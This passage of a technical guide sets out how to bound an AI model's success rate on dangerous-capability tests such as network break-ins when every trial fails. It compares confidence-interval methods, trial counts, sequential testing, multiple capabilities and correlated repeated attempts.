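Reporting the upper end of a standard two-sided 95% Wilson interval is therefore fairly safe. Getting that limit below 5% takes 73 failures with no successes, one more than the exact method requires at the same level. The Wilson limit becomes less safe when an evaluator correctly recognizes that a rule-out claim is one-sided and replaces 1.96 with 1.645.

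Wilson's method has a better-known defect near zero, but it does not affect rule-out claims. Brown and colleagues show that if the true rate is about 0.18/n, the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval drops to about 84%, even when n is very large. At that rate the model will usually score zero, but about 16% of the time it succeeds at least once, which puts the lower end of the interval above the true rate. They fix this by changing the lower end after one, two or sometimes three successes, and leave the upper end after zero successes unchanged.

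### Other methods at zero successes

Another common method, mid-P, also gives a different bound after zero successes. It modifies Clopper-Pearson by counting only half the probability of the observed result, which brings the coverage closer to 95% on average. No result lower than zero is possible, so the tail probability is halved entirely, and the equation becomes ½(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or (1 − p)^n = 0.10. The mid-P "95%" bound is therefore the exact 90% bound, which is 4.5% for 50 trials.

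The Agresti-Coull method adds imaginary successes and failures to the data and then computes the usual error bar. After 50 failures, its bound is just over 6%, slightly more cautious than the exact one. It is less cautious after 8 failures, where Garthwaite and colleagues get 29.3% from Agresti-Coull and 31.2% from the exact method.

The next table shows what each method would mean for a developer with a 5% threshold. The Bayesian row treats all success rates as equally likely before the test, as Jovanovic and Levy did.

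| Method for the 95% upper bound | Failures needed, with no successes | False clearance at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull | 63 | 4.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 59 | 4.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 58 | 5.1% |
| Wilson | 52 | 6.9% |
| Mid-P | 45 | 9.9% |

### The simulations of Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova

The main advice on this choice for AI evaluations comes from Bowyer and colleagues, who showed that the usual error bar fails on small test suites and then looked for a replacement. They focused on specialised benchmarks, which are often small because good questions are expensive to write. One set of 510 annotated contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

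Their simulation imitates a model that answers independent questions. They drew 100 success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 evaluations in total. For every evaluation they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, using five methods: the usual error bar, the bootstrap, a Bayesian interval that assumes all rates are equally likely beforehand, Wilson, and Clopper-Pearson. They then measured coverage, which is how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds changed the coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

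The bootstrap and the usual error bar both had coverage well below the stated level. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals had coverage close to the stated level even with few questions. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true rate more often than the stated level requires, so Bowyer and colleagues judged it too wide and recommended Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

They also tried success rates that were not spread evenly. In one set, the rates clustered around 50%. In two others, the rates clustered around 83% and 17%, to represent models that do well and models that do badly. Finally, they fixed the rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 evaluations for each. The Bayesian intervals became too wide when the true rates were clustered, but this effect shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. Otherwise the results were much the same.

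### Why average coverage is the wrong criterion for a safety claim

Bowyer and colleagues measured how close the coverage of a two-sided interval is to the stated level, averaged over all success rates. This is sensible for error bars on benchmark scores. A reader who sees hundreds of scores wants about 95% of the intervals to contain the true rate, and doesn't much care whether an interval is too high or too low when it misses. The score could be anywhere, so there is no reason to give any particular rate more weight. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on document retrieval, likewise says that for some applications, average coverage at the stated level is preferable to guaranteed minimum coverage.

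A developer making a safety claim is concerned with one success rate, the threshold, and one error, a bound that is too low. The simulation gives little weight to either. When every success rate is equally likely, every number of successes is equally likely too, so only one in 31 simulated evaluations with 30 questions would have zero successes, and only one in 101 with 100 questions. A method could therefore have excellent average coverage despite giving a poor bound after zero successes, and this is roughly true of Wilson's. Garthwaite and colleagues find that its one-sided 95% bound from 50 trials has an average coverage of 94.9%, even after they exclude the very low rates at which the bound is always right. But the coverage is only 92.8% for a model whose success rate is just above 5.1%, the bound after zero successes.

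The errors also won't average out over many safety tests. Coverage is worst when the true rate is just above one of the possible bounds. A developer who looks for the smallest suite that can clear a 5% threshold will pick the number of trials at which the zero-success bound first drops below 5%. This puts the threshold just above that bound, where coverage is worst. This is harmless with the exact method, because its coverage there is still at least 95%.

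Bowyer and colleagues' additional simulations do not settle the matter. The low rates they tried clustered around 17%, well above most thresholds for a dangerous capability. They also tried a fixed rate of 95%, which is more relevant because a two-sided Wilson interval has the same coverage at 95% as at 5%. But this is two-sided coverage, in which too many misses at one end can be offset by too few at the other.

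Their Bayesian alternative performs much better. After zero successes, it gives the same upper bound as the exact method would with one more trial, so its false clearance rate at a 5% threshold is 5.1%. The lower end of the two-sided version is above zero even when the model has solved nothing (0.05% after 50 failures), so the interval never contains the true rate of a model that cannot do the task at all. This does not affect a rule-out claim, which uses only the upper end.

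### Which method to use for a rule-out claim

The case for Wilson's method is that an overly strict test takes longer, because each extra practice network has to be built, and withholds clearance from harmless models. Wilson's formula is also simple enough for a spreadsheet. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes it as a compromise between the usual error bar, whose coverage is too low, and Clopper-Pearson, which many statisticians regard as the gold standard but also as overly conservative unless n is quite large. A false clearance rate of 6.9% instead of 5% is also arguably a small error compared with wrongly assuming that the trials are independent.

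But avoiding the error takes only seven more trials at a 5% threshold. A model with a true success rate of 1% would pass the 52-trial test 59% of the time and the 59-trial test 55% of the time. The longer test gives the developer a bound on false clearance that holds at every success rate, which is what people usually take "95% confidence" to mean. Agresti and Min give the traditional definition of a confidence interval in these terms, and Garthwaite and colleagues point out that the popular alternatives do not meet that definition.

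Several sources that generally prefer other methods make an exception for this situation. The particle-physics paper recommends Wilson's interval for most purposes but calls Clopper-Pearson the correct choice when it is essential to be conservative. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) accepts Wilson's formula only if the observed rate is not too close to zero or one. Brown and colleagues, whose paper did much to discredit Clopper-Pearson, still use it when there are no successes. One of the intervals they recommend, the Bayesian Jeffreys interval, has an upper limit of 8.0% after 30 trials with no successes. They consider this too small, and their modified version replaces it with the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit of 11.6%.

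Another option is to shrink the exact interval until its coverage, averaged over the rates the evaluator considers likely, is 95%. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) uses this method and gets shorter intervals than Wilson's, with better coverage, when the true rate is believed to be near zero. However, coverage may be bad at rates the evaluator thought unlikely. In a dangerous capability test, those are the rates of a model more capable than anyone expected, so the method is least reliable where a false clearance would do the most harm.

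A developer that finds the exact 95% bound too strict can openly use a lower confidence level. After 50 failures, the exact 93% bound is 5.2%, almost the same as Wilson's nominal 95% bound of 5.1%.

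## How many trials a claim needs

After a test, a developer uses an upper bound to find out what it may claim. To plan a test, it first chooses the threshold and then calculates how many practice networks to build. Each trial here is one attempt at a different network, because the calculations assume that trials are independent, and repeated attempts at the same network usually are not.

### Trial counts for zero successes

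As before, the claim requires that a model whose success rate is exactly p0 have at most a 5% chance of failing every trial.

(1 − p0)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p0) ≤ ln(0.05). Dividing by ln(1 − p0), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p0)

For a threshold of 5%, this is −2.996/−0.0513, or 58.4, so the developer needs 59 networks. The last column of the table gives a quick approximation, using the rule of three solved for n.

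| Threshold (p0) | Trials needed, all failures | 3/p0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | 14 | 15 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

Lowering the threshold to a tenth of its value requires about ten times as many trials. The developer's original suite of 30 networks is just large enough for a threshold of 10%. A threshold of 1% would take 299 networks, or nearly six years of work if an engineer needs a week to build each one. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the error level falls. At a 5% threshold, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the count from 59 to 90.

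Kaur applies the same formula to tests for harmful text, where a trial is one prompt and a success is one harmful output. The next table gives the probability that a model produces no harmful output in the whole test. If the threshold equals the model's true rate, this probability is the false clearance rate.

| True rate of harmful outputs | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
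| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

With 520 prompts, a developer can comfortably rule out a rate of 1%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass the same test more often than not, and it would pass a test four times as long more than twice as often as the 5% standard permits. Kaur calculates that meeting that standard takes 2,995 prompts for a rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

### Allowing a few successes

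A developer can decide in advance to pass a model that succeeds a few times. The number of allowed successes, c, is the largest number at which the model still passes. If X is the number of successes, the developer needs the smallest n for which a model at exactly p0 satisfies

P(X ≤ c) ≤ 0.05

This is the Clopper-Pearson equation with n as the unknown instead of p.

| Allowed successes (c) | Trials for a 5% threshold | Trials for a 1% threshold |
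|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

At a 5% threshold, allowing one success requires 34 more trials, and allowing a second requires another 31. A test can allow successes only if the claim is that the model rarely breaks in, because one verified success refutes the claim that it cannot.

### The chance that a safe model passes

Allowing some successes requires more trials, but a test that allows none fails many models that should pass. A model with a true success rate of 1% is well below a threshold of 5%, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a success. At a true rate of 2%, the chance is 30%. Only a model that almost never succeeds is very likely to pass, and even one with a true rate of 0.1% fails 6% of the time.

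Statisticians call the chance of passing such a model the power of the test. The 5% error level limits only the chance of false clearance, so the power can still be low. Power depends on the ratio of the model's true rate to the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.2% also has a 55% chance of passing the 299-trial test for a 1% threshold, since in both cases the true rate is a fifth of the threshold.

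Allowing successes raises the power while false clearance stays at or just under 5%. The table is for a threshold of 5%.

| Allowed successes | Trials | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 94% | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 99.6% | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | over 99.9% | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | over 99.9% | 93% | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | over 99.9% | 96% | 70% |

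To choose c and n together, the developer also has to specify the success rate it expects its model to have and the chance of passing it wants at that rate. Suppose these are 1% and 80%. The developer starts with c = 0, where 59 trials give a 55% chance of passing, and raises c by one at a time until the chance is at least 80%. The chance is 76% at c = 1 and 87% at c = 2, so the developer plans 124 trials with up to two successes. If it expects a rate of 2%, it has to allow up to six successes in 234 trials, which gives an 81% chance.

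The expected rate is the developer's guess, and the developer may have a motive to guess badly. But a wrong guess only changes how often a safe model fails the test, not the false clearance rate at the threshold.

### Why the developer must fix the allowance beforehand

Suppose the developer plans 59 trials with no allowed successes, and the model breaks into network 40. The staff decide from the logs that the network was unusually easy, and they pass the model. If they would have done the same for any single success, their real test was "at most one success in 59 trials", and a model with a true rate of 5% passes that test 20% of the time.

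A more careful team might build another 34 networks and apply the rule for 93 trials, which allows one success. This procedure would falsely clear a model at the threshold about 7.5% of the time, because the team would also have stopped and cleared the model if the first 59 trials had contained no successes. Such a model has no successes in the first 59 trials 4.8% of the time, and it has exactly one success in the first 59 and none in the next 34 another 2.6% of the time.

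One success in 93 trials therefore supports the claim if the developer planned 93 trials from the start, but not if it planned 59 and then extended the test. Many people find this odd, and Bayesians see it as a flaw in the whole approach, because a Bayesian calculation gives the same answer under either plan. But whichever calculation the developer reports, the extended test has a 7.5% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is at the threshold.

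A developer that has committed to a number of trials doesn't need to choose c separately. With 100 networks and a threshold of 5%, the exact upper bound is below the threshold after one success and above it after two, so c is 1. The developer also has to commit to stopping at 100 networks.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The extension from 59 to 93 trials is a mild case of a common habit, which is to keep testing until the result is favorable. Suppose the developer computes the exact 95% upper bound after every trial and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. With no successes, the bound first drops below 5% after 59 trials. With one success it does so after 93 trials, with two after 124, and so on.

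| Developer is willing to continue to | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| 59 trials | 4.8% |
| 93 trials | 7.5% |
| 124 trials | 9.3% |
| 153 trials | 10.6% |

The chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis keeps rising as long as the developer keeps testing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value continuously is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis. They add that AI practitioners often work with only 10 to 50 test cases and decide as they go which cases to run and when to stop.

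Stopping early because the result looks bad does no such harm. In the 59-trial test that allows no successes, the developer can stop at the first success because the model can no longer pass. This saves trials without changing which models pass.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the evaluator look at the result after every trial without inflating the error rate. The evaluator keeps a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be at two success rates, such as a threshold of 5% and an expected rate of 1%.

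1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each failure, multiply it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, because a failure is slightly more probable at a rate of 1% than at 5%.
3. After each success, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, because a success is only a fifth as probable at 1%.
4. If the ratio reaches 20, stop and clear the model.
5. If it falls to 0.2, stop without clearing the model.
6. Otherwise, run another trial.

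The limit of 20 is 1/0.05, and it works because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true rate is 5%, the ratio is multiplied by 0.99/0.95 with probability 0.95 and by 0.2 with probability 0.05. The average multiplier is therefore 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how long the game lasts. At true rates above 5%, the average multiplier is below 1, so the ratio is even less likely to reach 20. By the same argument, the lower limit of 0.2 guarantees that a model with a true rate of 1% fails the test at most 20% of the time. Wald's own limits are slightly narrower (16 and 0.21 in this example) and save a few trials, but they keep the error rates only approximately at 5% and 20%.

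With no successes, the ratio reaches 20 after 73 trials. Offsetting each success takes about 39 more failures, so clearing the model takes 113 trials with one success and 153 with two. The fixed test with the most similar error rates uses 124 trials and allows two successes.

| | Fixed test, up to 2 successes | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes if true rate is 1% | 87% | 89% |
| Passes if true rate is 5% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
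| Trials if the model never succeeds | 124 | 73 |
| Average trials if true rate is 1% | 124 | about 100 |
| Average trials if true rate is 5% | 124 | about 50 |

The sequential test needs 41% fewer trials for a model that never succeeds. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving for their version of Wald's test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability. The saving is smaller for a model that occasionally succeeds.

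The saving also depends on which test is used for comparison. The plain test with no allowed successes needs only 59 trials, 14 fewer than the sequential test. It is a version of Wald's test in which the expected rate is 0% instead of 1%. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 1/0.95, which takes it to 19.6 after 58 failures and past 20 after 59, while a single success permanently reduces it to zero. The 59-trial test suits a developer confident that its model will never succeed. A developer that expects an occasional success has a much better chance of passing with the sequential test.

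### Bounds that hold at any stopping time

Wald's test has an upper and a lower limit, but the guarantee against false clearance depends only on the upper one. If the developer ran out of money after 40 trials and resumed from the same ratio a month later, a model at the threshold would still have at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid, and they call a running score with this fair-game property an e-process.

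The developer has to choose the expected rate before the trials start, and a poor choice makes the ratio grow slowly. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that re-estimates the rate before each trial from the outcomes so far. The guarantee still holds because each estimate never uses the outcome of the trial it is applied to.

An anytime-valid test can also produce an upper bound. The evaluator tests every possible success rate and keeps those not yet rejected. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for scoring language models on a fixed pool of questions, uses this approach to build intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. It evaluates the most informative questions first and fills in the rest with predicted scores, which it corrects as real results come in. In experiments, it needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than the comparison methods to reach the desired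 precision.

That saving would not help a developer with a small suite. To apply its result beyond the pool, *CELEUS* widens the interval by an amount that depends on the pool's size. If half of the 5% error allowance goes to this step, the interval extends by 21 percentage points on each side for a pool of 50 networks, even if the developer tests all of them. Reducing this to 5 points requires a pool of 877 networks.

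*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler bound. It adds a margin to the observed rate of bad outputs and stops once the total is at or below the threshold. The margin, designed to hold at every sample size at once, is

√(ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the allowed error. With δ at 5% and no successes, the developer would need 1,222 trials to get below a threshold of 5%, against 73 with Wald's ratio. Most of the difference arises because the formula allows for the spread of results at a success rate of 50%, which is far larger than the spread near zero. An evaluator who wants an anytime-valid bound on a rare event should therefore use a method built on the likelihood ratio or something similarly sensitive to low rates.

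Even an anytime-valid method can't always certify a pass early. Zhou and colleagues study audits in which the auditor searches for a type of input on which the system performs badly, using each result to decide where to look next. The auditor can report a flaw as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but must use up a preset search budget before certifying a pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that any procedure that limits false passes to 5% would pass a sound system before the budget runs out at most 5% of the time, because the next search might still reveal a flaw. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed flawed systems because the plan seldom covered the inputs on which the system performed badly.

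### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability. Suppose a developer has ten suites, each for a different capability, with 59 tasks per suite, one attempt per task and a threshold of 5%. Whether the developer needs more trials depends on what it wants to claim.

A developer testing ten capabilities may want to claim that all ten success rates are below 5%, and to make no claim if any trial succeeds. If the claim is false, at least one capability has a success rate of 5% or more. The developer would make the false claim only if all 59 trials of that capability failed, which happens at most 4.8% of the time. Requiring no successes in the other nine suites can only lower that probability, so 59 trials per capability are enough.

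The developer may instead want to publish a separate verdict on each capability, clearing the ones that pass even if others fail. Each verdict still has an error rate of at most 5%, but the developer now has ten chances to make a mistake. If the model is exactly at the threshold for all ten capabilities and the suites are independent, the chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.952^10, or 39%.

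The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests. Each capability gets 0.5% instead of 5%, and the formula becomes

n ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.95) = 103.3

The developer needs 104 trials per capability, or 1,040 in all instead of 590. With this many trials, the chance of falsely clearing any of the ten capabilities is at most 5%, even if the results are related. The total less than doubles because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of the error level. With a hundred capabilities, each would need 149 trials.

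Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction from Simes's method, which ranks the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If any p-value is within its limit, the developer can conclude that at least one of the ten capabilities is below the threshold, but needs further steps to identify which. Simes's method is less strict than Bonferroni's, but it requires assumptions about how the results are related.

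The joint claim needs no correction for false clearance, but a safe model will often fail the test for it. A model with a true success rate of 1% on every capability has only a 0.3% chance of completing all ten 59-trial suites without a success. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is still only 55%. Allowing four successes in 181 trials per capability raises the 1% model's chance of passing to 69%, but the developer then has to build 1,810 tasks.

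A developer can also divide the error allowance unequally, for instance when tasks for one capability are expensive to build. With two capabilities, it could assign 4% to the expensive one, which then needs 63 trials, and 1% to the other, which needs 90. An equal split would require 72 trials for each. The developer must settle the split before it sees any results. In an example from Mandap and colleagues, someone runs two independent tests and then assigns the whole allowance to whichever has the smaller p-value. If both null hypotheses are true, the error rate can reach 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A developer that tests two capabilities and publishes only the more reassuring result can raise its error rate in the same way.

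### The mileage problem for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies the same formula to calculate how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A trial is one mile, and the event to rule out is a death. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the threshold is 0.00000109%, far lower than the one above.

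At 95% confidence, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet, which then had 55 vehicles, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years. Allowing one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, or 20 years for the same 100 cars. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

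Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence that self-driving cars are safe, whether measured by deaths or by injuries. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. But the cars would need more miles than that if they injured anyone, and Google's had already been in two crashes with injuries.

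Since then, Waymo has almost reached the mileage in the report. Its robotaxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The company now has a substantial result on injuries, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The 275 million miles would suffice for deaths only if none had occurred and the cars and their software had stayed the same throughout. Waymo could also collect its miles while running a commercial service, but a developer that has to rule out a dangerous capability before release cannot gather its trials that way.

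## Attempts, tasks and what counts as one independent trial

The trial counts so far assumed one attempt at each practice network. Developers often repeat tasks instead, because another attempt costs far less than a new network. Suppose the developer runs the model ten times on each of its 30 networks, starting afresh every time, and all 300 attempts fail. Counting each attempt as a trial gives n = 300 and a 95% upper bound of 1.0%, while counting each task as a trial gives n = 30 and a bound of 9.5%. With a threshold of 5%, the model passes only if each attempt counts as a trial.

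### Three rates that one count could bound

The developer might want to know the model's success rate on one network, such as network 17. Ten failures in ten attempts there give an upper bound of 25.9%. Using all 300 attempts on network 17 would lower the bound to 1.0% if they all failed, but the developer would learn nothing about the other 29 networks.

More often the developer cares about the average rate over new networks of the same kind, meaning the chance that a single attempt breaks into a network the model has never tried. The 9.5% bound holds for this rate no matter how similar the repeated attempts on a network are. If a network counts as solved when any of its ten attempts succeeds, none of the 30 was solved, so the chance of solving a new one within ten attempts is at most 9.5%. The chance of solving it in one attempt can't be higher.

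The developer might also ask what share of such networks the model can ever break into. Zero successes can't bound this share. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on every network could eventually break into all of them, yet it would have a 97% chance of failing all 300 attempts. To get a bound, the developer has to choose a minimum success rate, r, at which a network counts as solvable. If a share s of networks are solvable, the chance that ten attempts at a random network all fail is at most 1 − s × (1 − (1 − r)^10). Setting the 30th power of this to 0.05 and solving for s gives the bounds in the table.

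| Success rate at which a network counts as solvable | 95% upper bound on the share of solvable networks |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 9.5% |
| 20% or more | 10.6% |
| 5% or more | 23.7% |
| 1% or more | 99.4% |

Ten attempts per network therefore give almost no information about networks that the model would break into once in a hundred tries. Those networks matter if an intruder can try many times. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller sample to predict how many problems a model will solve within k attempts. They note that for large k, this number depends almost entirely on how many problems have success rates close to zero.

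A model with a lower average success rate can break into more networks if the intruder using it can keep trying. If every network had a success rate of 1.0% per attempt, an intruder who made 1,000 independent attempts on each would get into practically all of them. If the model instead always broke into 9.5% of networks and never into the rest, extra attempts would not get the intruder into any more.

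### Deriving a bound between 1.0% and 9.5%

The 1.0% bound is right if all the networks are equally hard for the model. The 9.5% bound is needed if the model always breaks into some networks and never into others, because nine of the ten attempts on each network then add no information. Most suites fall between these two cases.

The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how much success rates vary between tasks. It is the variance of those rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. It equals 0 when every task has the same rate and 1 when every rate is either 0% or 100%. If the average rate is 5% and ρ is 0.5, one success on a task raises the chance of success on another attempt at that task from 5% to 52.5%.

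To turn ρ into a bound, the developer also needs to assume how the success rates are spread across tasks. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average is a/(a + b) and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). The number of successes on each task then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. The chance that all m attempts at one task fail is

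(b/(a + b)) × ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) × … × ((b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1))

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a and b to a language model's results on 57 problems, then uses the same product to predict whether the model will solve a mathematics problem.

When ρ is 0.5, a + b is 1, so a is p and b is 1 − p. For ten attempts the product simplifies to

(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p/3) × … × (1 − p/10)

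After one failure, the chance of success on the next attempt is half what it was on the first. After nine failures, it is a tenth of what it was on the first, because the model probably can't break into a network where it has failed nine times.

The upper bound is the value of p at which the 30th power of this product equals 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of the product is about −p × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or −2.93p. Each network therefore counts as about 2.93 independent trials, and the whole suite as about 88. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/88, or 3.4%, and solving the equation exactly gives the same figure.

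### The design-effect shortcut

Survey statisticians have a quicker correction for correlated data, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With ten attempts per network and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 attempts have an effective sample size of 54, rounded down. Zero successes in 54 independent trials give an upper bound of 5.4%, which is above the developer's threshold, while the beta-binomial bound of 3.4% is below it.

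| Within-task correlation | Beta-binomial bound | Effective sample size | Design-effect bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 157 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 81 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 54 | 5.4% |
| 0.75 | 5.4% | 38 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 30 | 9.5% |

The two disagree because the design effect corrects the variance of the average score, while a zero-success bound depends on the chance of seeing no successes. Tasks with many successes strongly affect the variance, but the chance of seeing none depends only on whether each task has at least one success.

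In the beta-binomial example with a low average rate, the model succeeds in an average of 3.4 of its ten attempts on each network it breaks into at least once. If we pick a success at random and count the successes on its network, the average rises to 5.5, because networks with many successes are more likely to be picked. Dividing 300 by 3.4 gives the 88 trials of the beta-binomial calculation, and dividing by 5.5 gives the 54 trials of the shortcut.

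The shortcut looks too pessimistic here, but the 3.4% relies on the assumption of a beta distribution, which the developer cannot check. Suppose instead that the model always fails on most networks and breaks into the rest about half the time. With the same correlation of 0.5, the upper bound is 5.0%, much closer to the shortcut's figure. A developer who reports 3.4% should state the beta assumption.

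Kaur argues that evaluators should not put an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula. The formula is for a whole number of independent trials with the same success rate, and an effective sample size of 54.5 is not a count of such trials. The resulting bound loses the coverage guarantee that is the main reason to use Clopper-Pearson. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound on the raw counts, together with a second bound from a beta-binomial or similar model.

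US health statisticians do what Kaur advises against. NCHS's *Health, United States* uses a version of Clopper-Pearson that Korn and Graubard adapted for complex surveys, which uses effective sample sizes. According to NCHS, it performs well for proportions near zero and is generally conservative. That fairly defends the method as an approximation, and it was the more cautious choice in the developer's example. But statisticians can usually estimate a survey's design effect from its own data, which isn't possible for a test with no successes.

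### Why zeros cannot reveal the correlation

If every attempt fails, the results don't vary between tasks or within them. The estimated correlation, ρ, is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance, which in this case is zero divided by zero. The beta-binomial likelihood doesn't determine ρ either, because an average success rate of 0% fits the data perfectly, and at that rate every value of ρ fits equally well. According to a presentation on the website of FCSM, a committee on US government statistics, zero events make the estimated proportion zero, so the usual formula for the effective sample size can't be used.

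So the developer has to estimate the correlation from other data. It could use results from an earlier model that solved some of the same tasks, or from an easier suite on which the new model sometimes succeeds. It could also use near misses, for instance by estimating the correlation for gaining a first foothold in the network. Each option assumes that the correlation carries over to the new model's full break-ins.

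In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) show how much it can vary. They ran AI agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use problems with three levels of difficulty.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: solved | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-5: solved | GPT-5: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 23% | 0.56 | 62% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.75 |
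| 3 (hardest) | 7% | 0.30 | 44% | 0.63 |

The correlation was lowest where the model seldom succeeded, so a value estimated on easier tasks may be too high. Using that value would make the bound more cautious, but a pattern seen in two models is weak evidence that this will hold in general. Estimates from few attempts also tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, Mustahsan and colleagues got 0.43 from two attempts per question and 0.30 from 64.

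For the developer's 300 failures, correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 give beta-binomial bounds from 2.3% to 5.7%. The model passes a 5% threshold if the correlation is below about 0.7. A developer who can't justify a value that low should use the 9.5% bound, which doesn't require an estimate of the correlation.

A Bayesian calculation can average over the possible correlations instead of choosing one. Bowyer and colleagues tested this approach in a second simulation, in which questions came in groups, like several questions about one passage of text. They gave each group its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and varied the strength of the correlation from one simulated test to the next. They compared intervals that ignored the groups, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, with intervals that accounted for them, using either a Bayesian beta-binomial model or the clustered standard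 error, which widens the usual error bar when results within a group are alike.

Only the Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size. Its coverage was also close to right when the overall success rates were distributed differently. The clustered standard error gave too little coverage in small samples, and both it and the ordinary standard error are zero for an AI model that never succeeds.

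The Bayesian model had an advantage in this comparison because it assumed the same distribution of correlations as the simulation. A real suite may not follow that distribution, and data with no successes can do little to correct a wrong assumption. For the developer's 300 failures, the model gives a 95% upper limit of about 6%. This is higher than the 3.4% for a fixed correlation of 0.5 because the model also allows for correlations close to 1.

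### More tasks or more attempts

If the tasks already exist, the developer should spread its attempts over as many of them as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average score from n tasks with T attempts each as

(variance between tasks)/n + (variance within tasks)/(nT)

If the total number of attempts is fixed at nT (n tasks with T attempts each), only the between-task part of the variance can change, and it shrinks as n grows. In a worked example with 400 attempts, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each.

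The same holds for zero-success bounds. The next table divides 300 failed attempts in different ways, using the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | 95% upper bound on the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 60 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 30 | 10 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 300 | 44% |

Adding attempts to a fixed set of 30 tasks helps less and less. Going from 10 to 100 attempts per task lowers the bound from 3.4% to 1.9%. That improvement depends on the beta distribution, which allows for many tasks with low success rates that extra attempts would uncover. If the model's success rate on each network is either zero or one half, ten attempts are enough to distinguish the two cases, and more attempts leave the bound at 5.0%.

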